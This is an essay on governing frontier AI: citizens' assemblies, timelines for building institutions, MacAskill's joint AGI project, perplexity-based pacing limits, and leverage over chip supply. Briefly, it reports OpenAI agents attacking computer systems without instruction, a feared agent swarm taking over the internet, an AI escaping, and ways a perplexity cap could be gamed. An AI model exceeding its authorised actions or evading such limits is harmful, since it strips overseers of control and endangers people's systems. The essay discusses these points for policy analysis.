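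Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects the evaluators to fail because of how they are paid. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less for similar work, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

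A citizens' assembly could hire the evaluators, pay them from public money and set the thresholds, but it could not replace them. A retired teacher from Lagos has no commercial interest in whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, but can't tell from a company's records whether a training run has stopped. So a sceptical government would have to trust the evaluators as well as the citizens.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed a global assembly alongside local ones, with members chosen by lot. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemNext, says in Denizen's podcast *Citizens assemblies* that one reason to choose members this way is that they can't be re-elected, so they don't need campaign money and don't attract the lobbying that comes with it.

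If a global lottery gave everyone an equal chance, however, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 42 Americans and about 175 members each from India and China. The US government might not regard a body with four times as many Chinese as American members as a neutral witness. The Chinese members would also go home to a government that could punish them for their votes, and the organisers would need that government's permission to recruit them. Giving the United States and China equal numbers of seats might make the assembly more believable to both, but it would also make the assembly less representative of humanity.

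An assembly's members would have to decide which AI systems are too far beyond our understanding to build, rather than simply vote for or against AI. In a September 2026 interview, Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets (SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*). Tang thinks translation tools should keep getting better quickly, but that the computers that would go into systems beyond our understanding should instead do work that is known to be safe.

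### How a global consultation might work

A full global assembly would take years to organise, so Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, suggests starting with something faster and correcting it later. The result would be a global constitution for AI, written in three stages.

1. Companies use their AI models to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models turn the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for each region.
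2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the United Nations might convene, then approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

Landemore starts with the companies because they reach so many people. More than a billion people used ChatGPT each month by June 2026, and no government or broadcaster can hold a conversation with that many people in a single week.

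But the companies whose power the constitution is supposed to limit would be asking the questions and summarising the answers. Landemore admits that people who use chatbots may not be representative and that outsiders couldn't easily check how a model had turned millions of answers into a draft. The models' values are also often more extreme than the average person's, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth, according to The Economist's comparison of 25 leading models with people in 88 countries. The slower stages are meant to correct these problems, but if AI develops as quickly as Landemore fears, only the first draft might be ready when the world needs a constitution.

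### What has been tried

AI companies have consulted the public several times, and Landemore describes most of these exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to collect public input |
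| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | How chatbots should behave |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment went furthest, because the company trained a model on principles it had collected from the public with the Collective Intelligence Project. In some areas, this model gave less biased answers than the standard one, whose principles Anthropic's staff had written. That is useful evidence against the idea that the public would make a model worse. But for the new Claude constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic relied on a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts and by Claude.

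OpenAI seems to have fallen short of its ambitions. According to another transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI told Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could decide questions of AI policy. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, writes that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

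Meta ran its 2022 forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and participants discussed the subject online in small groups. By 2025, thousands of people had taken part in Meta's forums. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, the lab's associate director, Siu (2025), responded to reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines by observing that small groups across the industry still decide such rules in private.

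Governments have tried less. There is no sign that any national or global assembly on frontier AI met in 2025 or 2026. The clearest recent example is Snohomish County in Washington State, which asked 40 randomly selected residents how the county government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They met over three weekends and spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. They considered bias, accuracy and the environmental cost of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. But changing how a county's own offices use AI is far easier than telling a company not to train a model.

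### Who keeps the decisions?

Lovely calls the companies' consultations little more than "market research", because the companies decide whether and how to use the answers. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that his essays constantly argue for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely replied by asking whether the American public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour. He also asked whether any public would allow AI to improve itself if the question were put to a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit. Lovely compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who has built the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to giving governments a say in its use.

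Lovely clearly expects the public to say no, and polls suggest the same, but people who think AI is moving too fast may still want it eventually. An assembly that spent weeks hearing about new medicines as well as lost jobs might approve more development under strict conditions. Nobody will know until someone asks. A company that wanted to prove Lovely wrong could promise in advance to obey an assembly on one question where the answer might cost it money.

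Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and thinks the proposals for slowing down could be good in principle. But he objects that every one of them benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf would rather have the government enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm, and cites the former regulator Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more.

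This would deal with a company that breaks its promises. It would do less about a government that itself wanted to misuse the AI, or about the race with China, since the American government is part of that race.

### Could an assembly make anyone obey?

Landemore doesn't expect a global AI constitution to be legally enforceable. Its force would be like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which she admits many signatories violate every day. Governments and campaigners would appeal to the constitution, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips.

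An assembly has no chips to withhold, so governments would have to impose these penalties. As with Amodei's coalition of democracies, they would find it very hard to penalize the United States. Participation can easily have no effect without a commitment from those in charge. Two contributors to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warn that online platforms can involve people without giving them real influence.

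A constitution can give binding power to a body chosen by lot. In 2018 Michigan's voters amended the state constitution to take the drawing of electoral districts away from politicians and give the final decision to a commission of citizens. According to *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?* (Bagenstos, 2026), three rounds of random draws help to select the members, and the rules exclude political insiders and guarantee the commission money and its own lawyers. Its first maps were exceptionally fair to both parties. Bagenstos helped to draft the amendment, so he has some interest in its success, but he also describes the commission's biggest failure in detail.

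No world constitution exists that could do the same for a global assembly, but several governments could write an assembly into the treaty for a joint AI project. In the earlier example with nine governments, most of the danger came from a 2% chance that something would make all of them go along with an abuse at once. If changing whom the AI obeys also required the approval of an assembly, and the assembly had a 20% chance of going along, that risk would fall to 0.4%. Citizens who don't hold office have little to gain from a bargain between prime ministers, so they could provide some of the independence that a tenth government might not.

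The assembly would also block some good decisions. If it had an 80% chance of supporting a justified action, requiring its consent as well as that of six governments would lower the chance of approval from 91% to 73%. It would therefore be better to require its consent for changes to the model specification, which can usually wait, than for an emergency pause, which can't. The consent would also need a physical effect, such as renewing a permission that the computers need to keep running. Otherwise, governments that had agreed on an abuse could ignore the assembly.

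### Experts and the agenda

Michigan's commissioners relied on voting rights experts, who wrongly told them to keep the Black share of the voting-age population in certain districts between 35% and 45%. Detroit residents objected loudly and the commissioners had their own doubts, but they followed the advice, and a federal court struck down several districts as racial gerrymanders. Bagenstos points out that the rules carefully restrained politicians but not experts. The commission had hired only one outside lawyer on voting rights, and its general counsel treated that lawyer's advice as something to enforce.

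An assembly on AI would be even more dependent on experts, and many of the best work for the companies. If members hear only one evaluator, who reports that a new model is safe, they can hardly disagree. They can at least see what the disagreement is about when a second team, with the same access and a duty to look for faults, argues against the first.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) proposes leaving technical diagnosis to specialists. Citizens would decide which risks are acceptable, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. This would also let officials respond quickly, since an assembly that needs three weekends can't deal with an AI that escaped the same day. But experts' estimates of the chance of a disaster may range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. If citizens have said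 they will accept 1 in 10,000, the choice of whose estimate to use would determine whether the risk is acceptable, so the assembly should make that choice itself.

Organisers can also steer an assembly through the question they ask it. An American proposal, Tech Policy Press's *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, would put 100 representative people on a national council for two years, after three months of training in AI. They would select three AI constitutions but could not write one. Frontier companies would supply some of the candidate constitutions, and experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials. Members could choose the best options but could not object that all of them gave companies too much freedom. Letting members call their own witnesses, add questions and reject every option would fix much of this.

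A more basic criticism is that assemblies are temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on short-lived groups chosen by lot, and should pay attention to the enduring publics that shape how people act together. A trade union or protest movement that a government ignores can organise against it at the next election, which forty people who met for three weekends can't do on their own. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, similarly doubts that such groups can restore trust in politics. Assemblies might still make better decisions than the alternatives, but they would need parties, unions or campaigns to fight for those decisions.

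### Majorities and individual liberty

Citizens can decide badly even when nobody manipulates them. A majority could instruct a very powerful AI to suppress a religion or way of life it disliked. Small groups might not even be represented. If 40 people are drawn at random, there is a 45% chance that none belongs to a particular group that makes up 2% of the population. Reserving places would include such groups, but they would still lose the vote.

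The usual remedy is to protect some rights from majority vote, as many national constitutions do. An assembly could also have the power to block new uses of AI but not to order any, though someone would have to enforce that limit. Such an assembly could still do harm, for instance by keeping a useful medicine off the market, but it couldn't direct an AI against a minority.

### Giving everyone better AI, one step at a time

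Instead of such votes, Dickens prefers wide access to AI. Under his plan, everyone first gets a personal AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers then repeatedly build a slightly better model and give it to everyone, keeping each improvement too small for the new model to defeat all the existing assistants combined. A developer that kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. Dickens puts the chance that this plan would get around a developer's refusal to share at perhaps 1–10%.

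A crude calculation shows how small the steps might have to be. Suppose the public's assistants run on 20 times as much computing power as the leading developer has, and that strength is quality multiplied by computing power. The developer could then win only with a model more than 20 times as good as everyone else's. But if only a tenth of the public acted together, a model just over twice as good would be enough. The assistants would also have to run on computers that the developer didn't control. Most people today use AI that runs in data centres owned or rented by its maker, so the maker could switch off any assistants that opposed it.

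Dickens acknowledges other weaknesses in the plan. If attacking is easier than defending, a few malicious people with superintelligent assistants could do catastrophic damage, and he doubts that gradual steps would help. Many powerful AI systems with different goals might fight or threaten each other, causing great suffering. The plan also protects only those who can own an assistant, which excludes factory-farmed chickens and may exclude any digital minds that people create.

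The steps would also stay small only if nobody was free to take a bigger one, so Dickens thinks the plan needs a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way for the other parties to stop a country that broke the rules. A treaty to pause frontier AI would need much the same measures, so he sees no reason to think gradual access would be easier to achieve.

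## How long would it take to build, and is there time?

Intelsat launched its first satellite nearly four years after President Kennedy's announcement, which was quick for an international institution. Governments that want joint control of powerful AI may have less time.

### How long earlier institutions took

The table lists six institutions and laws that could serve as models for governing AI, from fastest to slowest. "First operation" means the first time each one did its main job. Intelsat's dates come from Forethought, and most of the UN's come from van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*.

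| | First serious proposal | Signed | In force | First operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | October 1943 | June 1945 | October 1945 | January 1946: first General Assembly | 2 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025: first bans apply | 3 years 10 months |
| Intelsat | May 1961 | August 1964 | August 1964 | April 1965: first satellite | 3 years 11 months |
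| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | September 1954 | 1957: first accelerator | Over 7 years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | Early 1960s: first inspections | About 8 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972: first inspection agreement under the treaty | About 14 years |

Any starting date for the UN is a little arbitrary. It took four years to build if we count from early 1942, when American officials began planning it in earnest, but Immanuel Kant was already writing about a federation of nations in 1795.

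A new institution can also take years to do anything useful. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but its inspectors didn't start work until eight years after the proposal. Most plans for joint control of AI rely on inspectors, so the agency's eight years may be a better guide than the UN's two.

The table includes only attempts that succeeded. Negotiators spent a decade on a protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Ryan recalls that the United States rejected the draft and left the negotiations in 2001. The convention still has no inspectors. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed much faster. The United States presented it in June 1946, and the Soviet Union had blocked it by the end of December.

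### What made the fast ones fast

The United States was in a hurry to set up Intelsat. Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, Kennedy asked aides how the country could win the space race. A global satellite network was one of the few areas where it already led. AT&T also planned its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries, and new transatlantic cables might have taken much of the business by 1966.

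American officials kept the negotiations small. Within a month of the 1962 law that created COMSAT, they decided to leave out the UN and developing countries, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to stall. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, which gave them more bargaining power but also saved time. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the agreement, so it was in orbit eight months after the signing.

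The UN had a similar start, coming out of a world war with the United States as a strong sponsor. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, whose note draws on about 20 hours of research, found that the American and British governments did most of the drafting. Other governments joined late and changed fairly little.

A joint AI project could have some of these advantages. MacAskill's version has only nine founders, and the companies that would do the work already have models and data centres. But Forethought points out that Intelsat's negotiations were quick partly because the Europeans were so weak. They considered threatening to build a rival system and realised they couldn't. The United States depends much more on its allies for AI chips than it did for satellites, so the allies could demand better terms, which could make the talks take longer.

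### How fast is AI moving?

In June 2026 Amodei called the difference in speed between AI and legislation "very painful". He wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for powerful AI, in the several years that Congress can take to act. He thought even the policies governments were starting to adopt were at least a year behind. His claim about Congress describes the past reasonably well, but his claim about AI is partly a forecast, since it assumes that models will keep improving with more computing power for another year or two.

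The best outside evidence on how fast AI is currently advancing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that tests AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay for the work.

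METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, an index that combines scores from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

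METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which it described as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose how far they depended on redacted material, much of which METR acknowledged had several plausible interpretations. A government trying to work out how long it has would therefore have to trust METR's judgement or obtain the evidence itself. Congress could subpoena it, an idea Mowshowitz (2026) endorses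 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Forecasts based on this trend are even less certain. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Todd thought research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Extrapolation is a weak method, but at least one prominent forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, recently guessed too low when he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

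If governments began serious talks in January 2027 and matched the UN's speed, a joint project would start operating in April 2029. At Intelsat's speed it would start in late 2030, and at the atomic energy agency's speed in about 2035. All of these dates are too late if Todd is right and the institution has to exist before AI takes over AI research.

But anyone planning to seize power with a robot army would have to build or buy the robots, which would take time. An institution established in 2030 could therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion and still be in time to prevent an army from obeying one person. Slower AI progress would also leave more time.

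Fast progress also makes the rules go out of date sooner. If the pace doubled, AI would advance as much during four years of negotiations as it used to in eight. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and let people keep using current AI. They thought it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it straight away, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. A treaty that took years to negotiate would need someone with the authority to update its technical limits, or it could be obsolete when it came into force.

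### Interim terms with a deadline

Countries can agree sooner if they leave their hardest disputes for later. Intelsat's members signed interim agreements two years after Congress passed the American law, although no other country had been consulted beforehand. The permanent agreements took four years, from the first conference in February 1969 until they came into force. Delegates needed three conferences, a preparatory committee and a working group, then had to wait for two thirds of the members to sign.

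The United States gained its early control by promising to renegotiate later. Forethought reports that American negotiators expected to lose influence in the permanent agreement and tried to make the interim one last as long as possible. The deal was still good for them because the decision they cared about most, which type of satellite to build, came early.

With AI, the same bargain could be terrible for the allies. The most important decisions might also come early, including whom the first superintelligence obeys. The allies could safely postpone arguments about profits or later members, but not the founders' vote on the model specification or the switches and split weights that are supposed to back it up.

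Temporary arrangements can easily become permanent. The UN Charter provides for a conference to review it, but none has met, and the text has hardly changed since 1945. France got its permanent seat on the Security Council largely because Churchill wanted another European power there, and still has it more than eighty years later.

Another problem with the deadline in MacAskill's draft treaty, five years after AGI or 2045, is that the five years might not have begun when the allies most need new terms. The draft, which appears in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. An AI could be good enough to run an army or automate research long before it could do plumbing more cheaply than a person. If members disagree about whether AGI has been reached, an expert committee decides.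 The draft doesn't make choosing that committee a major decision, so the United States could presumably appoint it alone.

A calendar date would be much harder to manipulate, but members also need a rule for what happens if they miss it. Otherwise, whoever likes the interim terms best can keep them by prolonging the talks. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) proposes that Congress give a new AI safety agency firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses them, as Congress did for hazardous waste. A treaty could similarly cut the American vote to 40% on 1 January 2030 unless members had agreed on something else, so that the United States would lose voting power by stalling.

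### A convention triggered by AI's progress

MacAskill has also proposed waiting until the danger is obvious and then moving very fast. Under this plan, published by Forethought, governments would agree in advance on a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would use technical tests, investment figures and economic data to decide when AI had crossed it.

The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and hold a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. They could give their views, but MacAskill expects the United States would still be in charge.

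MacAskill wants the threshold to be early enough that other countries' threats still matter, and late enough that politicians can see what is coming. By then, delegates could also use AI advisers much better than today's. A single dramatic date might persuade governments to act when a gradual speed-up would not. He thinks the United States could pause for a month and stay ahead, because its lead will probably be longer than that.

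The precedents for finishing a convention in a month are mixed. The Bretton Woods conference, which led to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, lasted 22 days in July 1944. That autumn, the four main Allied powers spent about seven weeks on what was effectively the first draft of the UN Charter. The San Francisco conference that completed it took two months.

But the San Francisco conference came at the end of a long process. An American planning committee had met 45 times over nine months and given President Roosevelt a draft in March 1943. By the end of that year, officials had settled most of the basic structure. The delegates had only a few major points left to resolve, and the Charter was only 9,000 words long.

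MacAskill's convention would have a far longer agenda. His ten subjects include limits on AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, protecting democracy once robots can replace soldiers, the rights of digital minds, and issues nobody has thought of yet. Delegates would have three days for each. AI could produce drafts in minutes, but a foreign minister would still have to ask their government what it was prepared to give up.

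After it was signed, the UN Charter took another four months to come into force, even with the war just over and strong support from both American parties. Roosevelt had brought Republicans into the planning because the Senate had refused to let the country join the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. If a convention on AI moved as fast as the San Francisco conference and approval took another four months, the pause would need to last six months. The American lead might not be that long. If the pause ended after one month, development would resume before any treaty was in force.

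It therefore seems plausible to finish one or two treaties in a month if a few governments have mostly written them beforehand, but it is not plausible to finish the full agenda. MacAskill partly anticipates this, since he expects a planned convention to encourage a lot of work in advance. That preparation may be the most valuable part of the idea, although it would also give the governments that wrote the drafts much more influence than those that joined only for the last month.

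The trigger could fail too. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR reached this view in November, four months later, even with extensive access. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A panel that had to wait for companies to hand over evidence, and then argue about what it meant, could easily act too late.

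A reader commenting on MacAskill's proposal raises the opposite problem, that governments might wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually. A convention that met on a fixed date, or sooner if the panel called for it, would avoid most of this problem.

### Slowing AI down

The remaining option is to slow AI down to give governments more time. If someone would gain a decisive advantage after two more years at the current pace, which is double the old one, returning to the old pace would give governments four years. Judging by how long earlier institutions took to build, that would be enough time to create a body like the UN or, just barely, Intelsat, but not another atomic energy agency.

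In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down in three steps.

1. Each frontier company lets in outside evaluators, as described earlier, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

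In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He changed his mind partly because AI was speeding up its own development, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI, though this forecast does little to promote it.

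He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But governments would have to do some of the slow work in his plan before it gave them that extra time. The evaluators can start quickly but don't slow anything down by themselves. The second step needs government support, because some kinds of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult, and the third needs international diplomacy.

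Companies might be able to do some of the second step without waiting. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

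Their suggested measure, perplexity, came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to the word fragment that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

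GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code. That is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was as uncertain about each next fragment as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

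This measure has a big advantage over a limit on computing power, such as the one in MacAskill's draft treaty. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and a limit on computing power misses those gains. A comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objects that perplexity doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by receiving rewards for good results. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If developers capped only the first stage, Kaplan expects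 they would put more effort into the second, which could be more dangerous. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so one company's 0.76 can't be compared with another's.

An independent body could deal with that last problem by testing every company's models on a secret set of texts. Stopping companies from cheating would be harder. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so would look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, and could be useful alongside other measures.

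Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best models overall. If this applied to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Combined with METR's estimate, that would return Anthropic to roughly its pace before October 2025. AI would keep advancing while governments negotiated, even if everyone obeyed the limit, but governments might have twice as much time.

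Someone also has to enforce the limit. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. If companies could lift the limits themselves, they would keep the control they have now. Such limits could still be a useful start, because a legislature that wanted to make them law would already have a definition and several years of data.

### Could a hasty institution be worse than a late one?

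People who want governments to slow down have good arguments too. Amodei, though impatient himself, admits that governments have "grave powers" and should usually not use them too hastily. He says Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because rules written before anyone understood the risks could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. This is one side of the Collingridge dilemma. It is hard to know what a technology will do until it is widespread, and by then it is hard to control.

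Rushing is most dangerous when the new institution would be powerful. A rushed treaty could give a joint project a monopoly on AGI without the founders' vote, as Forethought's draft would. Going a year without a joint project could well be safer than having a permanent one with that flaw. Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholders avoids some of this risk because it relies on existing laws.

Delay made nuclear weapons harder to control, though. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three years after the Baruch Plan failed. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, five countries had the bomb, and the treaty had to let all five keep it. If a country or company already has a decisive advantage in AI when negotiations begin, the others may likewise have to let it keep that advantage.

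Some parts of joint control are much safer to rush than others. If governments send inspectors into data centres too early, they waste some money and annoy some companies, but they can withdraw the inspectors later. The same is true of a duty to report accidents, or a power to pause training that expires after ninety days. Governments could agree on these within months and learn from using them. They would have good reason to take longer over setting up a monopoly on AGI, because they might never be able to undo it.

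## Would the leading country agree, and could it be held to its word?

Joint control of AI won't do much unless the leading country joins. That country has the most to give up, because it could otherwise hope to control the most powerful AI alone. The countries that would have no say without a deal have the most to gain, but most of them have little to offer in return.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the US government values sole control of superintelligence at 100, a joint project at 60, and losing the race at 0. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning alone, going alone is worth 80, so it refuses to share. Other countries can change its mind by making the joint project more valuable or success alone less likely. If they cut its chance to 50%, going alone is worth 50 and sharing becomes the better choice. The Netherlands can perhaps change these numbers, but New Zealand can't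 do much to change them, even though it would benefit greatly from a deal.

### What the United States would get

In the note Forethought published, MacAskill lists several reasons for the United States to join "Intelsat for AGI", including money. On a $1 trillion training run, the other founders and later members would pay up to $380 billion. But they would receive equity in return, and countries in good standing would get a tenth of the equity free. If the paying members covered that tenth, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost for 52% of the profits. Sharing costs therefore helps the United States only if it can't raise the money itself or wants others to bear some of the risk.

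MacAskill also expects a joint project to attract better researchers. Foreign researchers may become nervous about helping to build AGI that would leave the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best Americans may not want to work for a government project. He thinks an international project could recruit both groups and persuade them to accept strict security. This is hard to test, and companies already attract researchers with very high salaries.

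The most valuable incentive is probably a secure supply of chips. Members could give the project priority, help manufacturers expand, and refuse to supply countries that broke the rules. MacAskill thinks the manufacturers needn't lose money, because the project would buy so many chips. But American companies already get most of the advanced AI chips, so a promise of priority is worth much only if they might otherwise lose it.

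Finally, he thinks a joint project would be more legitimate than an American one and would have more checks against one person taking power. Congress might value those checks, but they would restrain the president, who would have to sign the deal.

### What other countries could threaten

The threats below come from MacAskill's list. Each would also hurt the country that carried it out.

| Threat | Harm to the United States | Cost to the country making it |
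|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips or chip-making equipment | Slower growth in computing power | Lost exports and American retaliation |
| Supply China instead | A stronger rival | A break with Washington, and a stronger China for the allies to face too |
| Ban its citizens from American AI projects | Fewer researchers | Lawsuits, and emigrants who change citizenship |
| Close its market to American AI | Lost revenue | Its own businesses and hospitals lose the best AI |
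| Build a rival project | No monopoly | Tens of billions of dollars, and a more dangerous race |
| Buy chips and reserve them for a joint project | Fewer chips for American companies | Expensive chips that lose value while they sit idle |
| Attack American data centres | Delay | Possibly a war with the United States |

MacAskill grants that many of these seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they knew AGI was close and feared that whoever built it could disempower them. He adds that even a weak threat might work, because his plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions. That helps less than it seems to, because the parts of the plan that would actually restrain a president, the founders' vote and the shut-off switches, are also the parts Washington would resist most.

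American leaders who believed AGI was close would also value sole control more. If sole control were worth 200 instead of 100 in the example, even a 50% chance of winning alone would be worth more than sharing. MacAskill still thinks a deal is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, though he thinks they probably won't. His view is convincing if those leaders also fear losing control of the AI, since that would make a slower joint project more valuable too, but less convincing if they trust their engineers to keep it under control.

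### Could chip suppliers force a deal?

The chip supply chain is the best test of these threats, because the allies make things that the United States could not replace for years.

- **The Netherlands.** ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It sold 48 of them in 2025 for about €11.6 billion, over a third of its revenue.
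- **South Korea.** SK Hynix and Samsung made about four fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. AI chips need this memory to feed them data quickly enough. The American company Micron made most of the rest.
- **Japan.** Japanese companies make about nine tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print patterns. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply it for EUV printing.

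The Dutch threat would work slowly, because chip factories would keep using the EUV machines they already have. A ban on new ones would only limit how fast production could grow. Production would suffer sooner if ASML also stopped servicing the existing machines. But most of those machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, not the United States. To hurt American AI companies, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, which would disrupt the supply of phones and computers everywhere. The lost EUV sales would equal about 1% of Dutch GDP, which the country could survive.

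South Korea could act faster by withholding memory chips. Nobody can finish an AI chip without memory, and Micron could not quickly fill the gap. But South Korea would be taking a far bigger risk, because chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025 and roughly 28,500 American troops help to defend it against North Korea.

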